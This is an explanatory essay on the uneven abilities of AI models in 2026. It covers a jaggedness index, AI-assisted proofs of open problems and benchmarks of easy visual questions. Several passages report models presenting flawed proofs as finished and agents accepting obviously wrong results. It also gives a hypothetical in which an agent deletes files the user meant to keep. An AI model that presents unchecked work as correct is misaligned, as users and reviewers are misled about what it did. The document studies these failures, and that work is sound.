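# Why AI models that solve expert-level problems still make confident mistakes and judge poorly which problems matter

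## What it means for an AI's abilities to be uneven

The leading AI models of 2026 outdo most experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find trivial. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, presents a test in which models look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

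Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, meaning that a model's abilities are uneven compared with the usual human pattern. The comparison is needed because every person is better at some things than at others, and nobody finds it strange that a good lawyer cannot repair a gearbox. But an AI model can have one skill and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. A person who can write a proof in number theory can also count mugs, so an observer who sees a model write the proof assumes that it can count mugs too.

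### How developers build and test these models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of settings that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, software runs the network over an enormous body of writing and adjusts it to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Most of a model's knowledge of history, chemistry or programming languages comes from this stage.

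A network with only this training continues text and may not answer a question put to it. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers, and then on human preferences, by having people compare answers to the same prompt and making the preferred kind more likely. The most recent large addition is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model tries a task with a definite answer, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, an automatic check grades the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to a pass. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka describes human feedback as the main development of 2022 and checkable rewards as that of 2025, with pretraining still the foundation for both. Models trained with these checks learned to break a problem into intermediate calculations, which, according to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, looks like reasoning to people.

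Software can check a proof very strictly, but no comparable program can assess whether the question was worth the work. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a mathematical argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, once several independent checkers had accepted it.

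A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Each independent answer is an attempt (also called a "rollout" or "sample"). Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The mug question comes from a benchmark of 544 prompts. Kelly and colleagues gave every prompt to each of 18 models six times, for 3,264 attempts per model, and repeated this at different effort settings. A statement that a model "can" or "cannot" count mugs is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number of attempts and the effort setting.

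An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner. Small error rates do more damage when a task has many steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and mistakes are never corrected, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) estimates that models since GPT-4 (2023) do better on long tasks than this calculation predicts, though still far worse than people. The paper suggests that much of people's advantage comes from monitoring their own work and recovering from mistakes.

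A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, when asked, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Calibration can be judged only over a large batch of answers. It is also different from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and gives 50% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

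### How the idea developed

Researchers noticed that AI's abilities were uneven before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and AI researchers have repeated it ever since, often as fact. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has tested it, and that it really describes which problems the field finds worth working on. If researchers mostly discuss the tasks where machines surprise them, those tasks will fit the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

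The objection to Moravec also applies to the collection from Kelly and colleagues, who kept only questions that at least one model had failed and where a failure would look absurd. The collection is good for measuring how often today's models fail easy questions of that kind, but it cannot show how common such questions are in ordinary use.

The use of "jagged" to describe AI's uneven abilities comes from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with management consultants. This frontier separates tasks that AI does easily from others that seem about as hard but are beyond its abilities. On 25 July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models solve complex mathematics problems but still struggle with what he called "some very dumb problems". His example was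 a model that had wrongly answered which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied to the post three minutes later with a link to the paper, and that Karpathy allowed that he might have come across the wording before.

Researchers now use "jaggedness" to mean several things. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists unevenness across tasks, across model sizes (larger models sometimes do worse), across reasoning effort (more steps can lower accuracy) and across problem complexity (performance can collapse as problems get harder). For someone who has to rely on a model, the most troublesome property is probably that its imperfections are local and opaque, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes.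 A change of phrasing or formatting can change whether an answer is right, and a model that is very good on average is still hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it will fail.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into a number. Their group, at Google DeepMind, starts from a set of tasks and a human population that has done the same tasks. For each task they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average), and compute

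z = (x − μ) / σ

A model's z-score on a task is the number of human standard deviations it stands above or below the human average. The paper clips this score, so that anything above a limit C becomes C and anything below −C becomes −C, with C = 3 as an example. Without a limit, one task at which a computer is thousands of times better than any person would outweigh all the others, and a task that no person can do at all would give an infinite score. The paper acknowledges that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggests tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (z = 2.3).

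The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. With N tasks and an average z-score of z̄,

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J measures how unequal a model's scores are, whatever their level, and runs from 0 to C. A model that scores two standard deviations above people at everything has a J of 0, and so does a model that scores two below at everything. A strength in one area does not cancel a weakness in another.

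The worked example uses two Google models from 2025 and two tests, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. AIME 2025 is a 15-question competition exam for strong school mathematicians. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
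| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that distance is 3.01, so J is about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro the distance is 1.82, so J is 0.91. The newer model improved on both tests but far more in visual reasoning, so its profile is smoother.

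Morris and colleagues point out that their two-task example only illustrates the method, and its result depends heavily on the choice of tests. A perfect AIME paper gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 result gives 1.57, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a J of about 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, which left it almost no room to score higher and helps to explain why the gap narrowed. The example also measures mathematics against experts but visual reasoning against ordinary people. If it measured both against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, and J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be near 2.

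A fuller profile needs a principled list of tasks. The list could follow the roughly ten to twenty categories psychologists use for human cognition, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the jobs people give to AI. Morris and colleagues see merits in each approach and leave measuring real models to later work. Any such profile also averages over whole tasks, so it misses unevenness within a task, where a model answers one version of a question correctly and fails the next.

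### The human yardstick

One objection to calling an AI's abilities uneven is that the standard is human, so "uneven" partly means "unlike us". Morris and colleagues accept that the standard is human. They call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people in aggregate, however uneven the human profile might be by another standard. Karpathy also remarks in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that human intelligence is jagged in its own way.

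Some evidence suggests that people and AI models do badly on different kinds of questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. People did best on questions about pictures (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). The 18 models, tested on the smaller set of questions that passed screening, showed the reverse order, with 83% correct on pictures and 98% on mathematics and rules. Over 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Because some model had already failed each question in the pool, the correlation describes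 this collection and not tasks in general, but it does show that how easy a question is depends on who or what is answering it.

Morris and colleagues keep the human baseline because many worries about safety and usability concern the difference between what people can do and what a model can do. A user who sees a model do brilliant work in one area may overestimate its worst performance elsewhere and trust it too far. That mistake comes from a human expectation, so a human baseline is the right one for catching it. This defence seems sufficient for deciding when to rely on a model, but it gives less support for inferring from a high J that something is wrong inside the model.

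We can identify some faults without comparing the model to people. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each answer in a batch and only 60% of them are right, it is overconfident, even if people would do worse.

### Four failures

Jaggedness covers several kinds of failure that need different tests. Errors on easy tasks, like the miscounted mugs, are the simplest to establish because researchers need only an answer key and evidence that people find the task easy.

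When a model doesn't recognise its own error, it presents the work as correct. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 for a web application to practise three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, with a board and draggable pieces, but most often filled the application with impossible positions. In one position, from the agent Claude Code, it is White's turn although Black is in check. The agent had loaded a chess library that could have tested the position, but didn't use it to do so. The demonstration used models that are now about a year old and gives no count of trials, and Mineault and colleagues expect later releases to fix this particular fault. It still shows why making an error and failing to catch it need to be measured separately. For example, a model that miscounts a set of mugs but gives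 its answer only 40% confidence has made an error, but has also indicated that the answer may be wrong.

Misread intent begins with an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed to do what the user wants. For example, someone asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and it deletes old drafts they meant to keep. Every command ran correctly, but the result didn't match what the user wanted and never wrote down. A test for this kind of mistake therefore has to specify in advance what the user wanted and whether the model could have inferred it or should have asked.

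Choosing problems poorly is a failure of research taste, which is the ability to judge which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what their results mean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence either way about how well a model chooses problems, because mathematicians had agreed for generations that this one mattered. It may take years to learn whether a problem was a good choice, and expert opinion, the usual substitute until then, can be wrong.

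The evidence on these failures includes individual cases, controlled tests, comparisons of models' judgements with experts', and research ideas that someone later carried out. Workplace trials show what happens when people use the models, and training experiments test theories about the causes.

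## Single cases: open problems solved and confident mistakes by the same kind of system

AI models settled several famous open problems in the autumn of 2026. Earlier the same year, similar models wrote proofs that looked complete but were wrong. To judge either kind of case, readers need to know who chose the problem, how much people helped and how the result was checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

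The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n differs by no more than about √n from the number expected if every whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. They conjecture that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

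Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a member of staff told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the line. Levent Alpöge's successful work with Claude came later, and his timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

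In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. An older method, Stepanov's, proves a similar statement about curves by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated vanishing with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is his own account, and his employer sells the model, but it is easier to believe because he is a number theorist giving away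 credit for the most famous result in his field.

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof without anyone reading it through. They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis as mathematicians mean it, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement and that every step is valid. To check the steps, they used programs that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The theorem is therefore about as certain as any in mathematics, but its proof is hard to understand. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

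### Three results in theoretical computer science

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers have fast methods for the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method for the permanent exists if the method may use only additions and multiplications. Here "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows.

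Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). With logarithms to base 2, this equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). That power keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker, but it also eventually exceeds every fixed power. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean certificates, and that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than either proof shows to be necessary. He credits the two companies but doesn't say what their staff contributed.

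The same post mentions a result that people checked by hand. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

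The third result settles a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials that take bits as input and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the output tends to change when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if the output varies appreciably across inputs, at least one bit has substantial influence, with a lower bound that depends on the polynomial's degree d and not on the number of bits. The new proof puts that bound at roughly 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this limits quantum computers. A quantum algorithm that reads its input T times corresponds to a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the answer is nearly settled. For yes-or-no questions,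 it needs only polynomially more reads than the quantum algorithm on most inputs.

David Turturean and Jim Halverson led this effort at the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an internal Claude model inside the company's own research software. Aaronson does not know how much that software added. He had not yet understood the proof when he wrote, but he trusted it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it, four of whom had already written an exposition.

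### Proofs that looked finished and were wrong

Abouzaid, Blumberg and other mathematicians (2026) set up the First Proof project to test AI models on research problems whose answers are not online. In *First Proof*, they published ten questions that had come up in their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The Sociable reports that in the team's own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

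OpenAI ran a more advanced internal model on the same questions and posted its attempts on 14 February 2026. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), published six days later, gives five of the ten attempts a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had at first also believed the proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The post does not describe the flaw. It says that people sometimes suggested the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand steps after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Both the model and the staff who selected the proof missed the error. Outsiders caught it within a week, but they had the official solution to compare it with, and an error in a proof of a problem with no known solution could go unnoticed for much longer.

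*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the project's second round, which had stricter rules and tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built around publicly available models. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later drew on the 39 resulting proofs to test methods of finding errors. The researchers discarded one system whose proofs contained many errors each, then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 that remained, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. These counts don't give a failure rate for the whole round, because leaving out the worst system makes the share of flawed proofs too low, while referees may agree more readily about a bad proof than a good one, which would make it too high. But they do show that wrong proofs were still common among good systems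 in late May 2026.

Claude made a different kind of mistake about the Riemann proof itself. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, someone asked Claude how likely such a proof was within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". One unlikely event does not show that a forecast was unreasonable, and human forecasters also missed this one, estimating a week before the announcement that a proof would come in 2035. But Claude had no good grounds for dismissing higher estimates, and it overlooked that people tend to ask such a question when something has just happened.

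### Right and wrong in the same release

The First Proof attempts came from models months older than the ones behind the November results, so comparing the two mixes up how uneven a model is with how fast models improve. A release from OpenAI on 6 October gives a cleaner comparison, because an internal model produced both the good and the bad results. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One manuscript, 199 pages long and certified in Lean, gave the first proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they might lie. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that this result took more than OpenAI's standard procedure, which used about three hours of ordinary computing per problem.

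Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. At least one of the three is dated 18 September, so the error seems to have gone unnoticed inside the company for more than two weeks. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics.

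Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but at that point nobody could have read more than a fraction of the release, and only 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Aaronson observed in November that no AI result with such a certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The certificate probably explains much of this difference. Lean rejects faulty steps, so a model can make many errors on the way to a proof and still finish with a correct one. The finished proof doesn't show how many errors the model made. Without such a checker, some of those errors reach the reader.

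### An old result announced as new

Lean can check that a theorem is true, but not whether someone has already proved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open questions. GPT-5 had only found solutions to the ten problems that were already in print, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, objected within days that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

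Weil made the public claim in this episode, which people often cite as a blunder by an AI model. GPT-5 had done something useful by finding papers that the person who keeps the list had missed. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to establish that a result is new, and of how eager a company can be to announce one, than of what a model does when it is wrong.

### Who chose the problems

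People posed all the problems in these success stories: Riemann in 1859, Valiant in the 1970s, Aaronson and Ambainis in 2009. Experts had already agreed that the problems mattered, and nobody asked a model to choose one. The cases therefore do not show that models are unable to choose problems.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a set of unsolved problems for models to attempt. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems, an editorial board judged whether they were notable enough, and only problems whose solutions a computer can verify were eligible. This is a sensible way to measure problem-solving, but it doesn't measure how well a model judges which problems matter, because people have already chosen them.

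In some of the cases, a model made smaller choices. In August, Claude made progress on a question next to the one it had been given, and in the autumn it chose the chain of theta lifts. Such choices are part of research, but work on the proof soon shows whether they help, while choosing a problem brings no such quick feedback. Leech and colleagues also mention an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, 90 of which the October release addressed. Even a good ranking could simply repeat what mathematicians have written about well-known problems. A proper test would need unfamiliar questions and a later measure of which ones were worth the effort.

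### Possible, but how often?

Epoch AI rightly calls results like these an "existence proof". One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot make major contributions to mathematics. Similarly, one wrong proof written up as complete refutes the claim that a capable model will always notice when it has failed. Neither case shows how often such results occur, because that requires a count of all the attempts.

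Companies seldom publish how many problems their models tried. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results", which leaves that number open. If a model has a 1% chance of solving any one problem on a list and makes independent attempts at 300 of them, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An announcement of that success would look the same as one from a model that solves every problem it tries.

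The October release is unusual because outsiders know roughly how many problems the model attempted. It produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions is about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. These rates depend heavily on which problems are on the list, and solving 6% of major open problems is still remarkable.

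A smaller project reported all its outcomes from the start. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Hearing about only the 23 or only the 8 would give a misleading impression of how good the system is.

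Publicity also distorts how often models seem to fail. If a model gets one answer in a million absurdly wrong, a screenshot of that answer can spread widely, while people rarely share the correct ones. Embarrassing mistakes also keep getting mentioned. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that a model had disproved an Erdős conjecture, eWeek's report brought up Weil's deleted post from the previous October. To measure how often models fail, researchers have to fix the questions in advance and count every answer.

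## Tests made of questions that people find easy

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark that includes the coffee mugs, has fixed questions and counts every answer. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote it to measure what they call the reliability floor, which is how often a model gets a task right on every repeated attempt and close variant. Most benchmarks measure something closer to a ceiling, the hardest problems a model can solve at least some of the time.

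### Writing and filtering the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. They sorted these and similar examples into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reordering text and following arrows. In May and June 2026 they wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain, people had to be able to solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. They gave each question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, which left 321 questions.

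Each question became the seed of a family. The team wrote variants that changed names, order, layout or colours but kept the task the same, and at least one of seven models had to answer each variant wrongly. In one family, the pictures show words in coloured letters. For the seed question, the model must name the colour of the second letter in every word, and for one variant, the colour of every vowel. Six seeds yielded too few variants that met the requirements, which left 315 families.

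The team then removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people who tried the seed question had solved it, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous pictures, wrong answer keys and unfaithful variants. It also dropped a surplus variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four prompts. Of these 544 prompts, 316 include a picture. People had answered 90.8% of the remaining seed questions correctly, typically in about a minute.

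### One right answer or sixteen

The exam has three main scores. Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The other two scores are probabilities for a hypothetical 16 attempts at a family of prompts, four at each prompt. Success at least once is the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts is right, and success on all 16 is the chance that all of them are right.

The 16-attempt scores are estimates from the six answers that each model gave to every prompt. If c of the six are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

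C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the values for its four prompts, so a family with 23 right answers out of 24 scores only one third. The measure is meant to be severe, because someone who builds a model into an automatic process needs it to work on every call.

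The table shows eight of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested. The last column is calculated from single-try accuracy.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
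| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models answer an average of 85.8% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts, although their scores on a single try are almost perfect. All 18 models answer at least 98.5% of questions correctly at least once, so that measure barely separates them. Some of the lower scores are partly due to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and without refusals its score on all 16 would be 67.4%.

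If every attempt had the same independent chance p of being right, all 16 would be right with probability p¹⁶. For GPT-6.2 Astra that is 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the model reaches 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few prompts. It gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Its scores for individual prompts imply that most of these errors came from around 11 prompts that it got wrong every time. On nearly all the others it was right six times out of six.

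GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on all 16 attempts comes from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. When answers vary from run to run, a user can ask several times and take the most common answer, which will often be correct, but this doesn't help with prompts that the model always gets wrong.

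### Missing skills or unlucky prompts?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying capability, since they solve almost every family at least once. This is a lenient test of capability, because a model needs only one right answer in 16 to pass. It could misread the same picture every time and still get full marks for the family.

The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. If a model lacked a skill, failing one prompt should make it much more likely to fail the other three, but the link is weak. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one prompt. A model that fails to name the colours on one sign usually names those on the next sign correctly. The jaggedness index doesn't show this unevenness within a single task because it averages over it.

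Models from different companies also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Of the 108 answers to that prompt, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. The cause could be a weakness the models share or a fault in the question.

The team had checked this family by hand. In an audit of the whole exam, Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures and judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly right. But that figure covers all 18 models, and the weaker ones made most of the errors. GPT-6.2 Astra always fails only about 11 prompts, so even three or four faulty questions would explain a good part of its remaining failures.

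### Pictures and reasoning effort

Errors of visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element.

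The nine best models were right on all 16 attempts for 83% to 97% of the text-only families, but for only 64% to 89% of the families with pictures. Counting errors would be less informative, because 58% of the prompts include pictures and many errors would involve them even if models saw as well as they read. People found the picture questions the easiest, which is why the correlation between human and model accuracy is −0.64.

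Extra reasoning helps far more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score on all 16 attempts rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. Averaged over the 18 models, more effort added 28.5 points on questions about following constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, though some of that drop may be chance because there were only 51 vision families. The gains on vision are probably small because the added steps build on whatever the model first took from the picture.

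The effect varies widely between models, however. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four companies' models on charts of 61 symbols, like an optician's, by asking which way each symbol pointed. Switching from the fast mode to the thinking mode raised xAI's Grok from 64.1% to 96.6% and Google's Gemini from 43.0% to 64.4%. Claude hardly changed (76.3% to 78.9%), and OpenAI's GPT fell slightly, from 97.0% to 93.3%. The instructions also mattered. Claude, when used through its programming interface, scored 98.6% with the full instructions and 50.1% with a shortened version. Reading a chart also requires keeping one's place over 61 symbols, so working more carefully could help a model even if it saw each symbol no better.

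### Pictures that need more than a glance

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, use pictures that nobody can take in at once. In one task of their benchmark, ActiveVision, the solver follows a rope through its crossings and lists the labelled points along the way. In another, the solver counts the patches of cloth whose outline matches a template. The solver has to keep looking back at the picture because a short description would leave out details that the answer depends on.

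A program draws each picture from random numbers and records the right answer. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph. The test has 85 questions, with five pictures for each of 17 tasks. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. Their scores also show that the image generator rarely made the recorded answer wrong.

The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, solved 9 of the 85 questions (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 still answered 2 correctly. Raising its effort from none to the maximum increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% and its cost nearly a hundredfold.

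The scoring is strict, since a count that is off by one earns nothing, but many of the mistakes were large. On the three tasks that ask for an ordered list along a path, models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none got a whole list right. On the counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more of them. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the differences between two panels, the models missed 73% to 100% of the real ones, depending on the model and its effort setting, and some runs answered "none" almost every time.

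Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code did better. Claude Code with Fable 5 solved 50.6% and OpenAI's Codex 37.6%, taking 12 to 14 minutes per question. Their code worked well for matching shapes but often misclassified shadows and textures as objects. In one maze, the code labeled a shadowed hedge as a corridor, which connected two separate openings. The agent accepted the resulting path, even though the error was obvious in a picture it had just produced.

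GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on single tries at Humanity's First Exam and 10.6% on ActiveVision. People find both tests easy, so how often a model fails "easy questions" depends heavily on which ones it is given. ActiveVision's results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and newer models would probably score higher. It would be surprising if they had fully caught up with people, since vision is still where most of them lose points on the Google exam.

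### Reading a clock

ClockBench tests whether models can read analogue clocks, using 720 questions about 180 clock designs. When it appeared in 2025, the best model scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by March 2026, compared with about 90% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%, the lowest of the 15 models shown, while ranking first on a popular leaderboard where people vote between chatbots.

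The models also made larger errors than people did. People who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Stanford HAI also describes an experiment in which models were trained on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but not on real photographs or unusual dials, and a model that confused the hour hand with the minute hand also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

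Newer models probably read clocks better. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper on generating pictures of clocks that show a requested time, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, together with a specialised clock reader, to check the results. The models of 2025 read clocks too poorly for that job. This is only indirect evidence of progress, because generated pictures of ordinary wall clocks may be easier to read than ClockBench's 180 designs.

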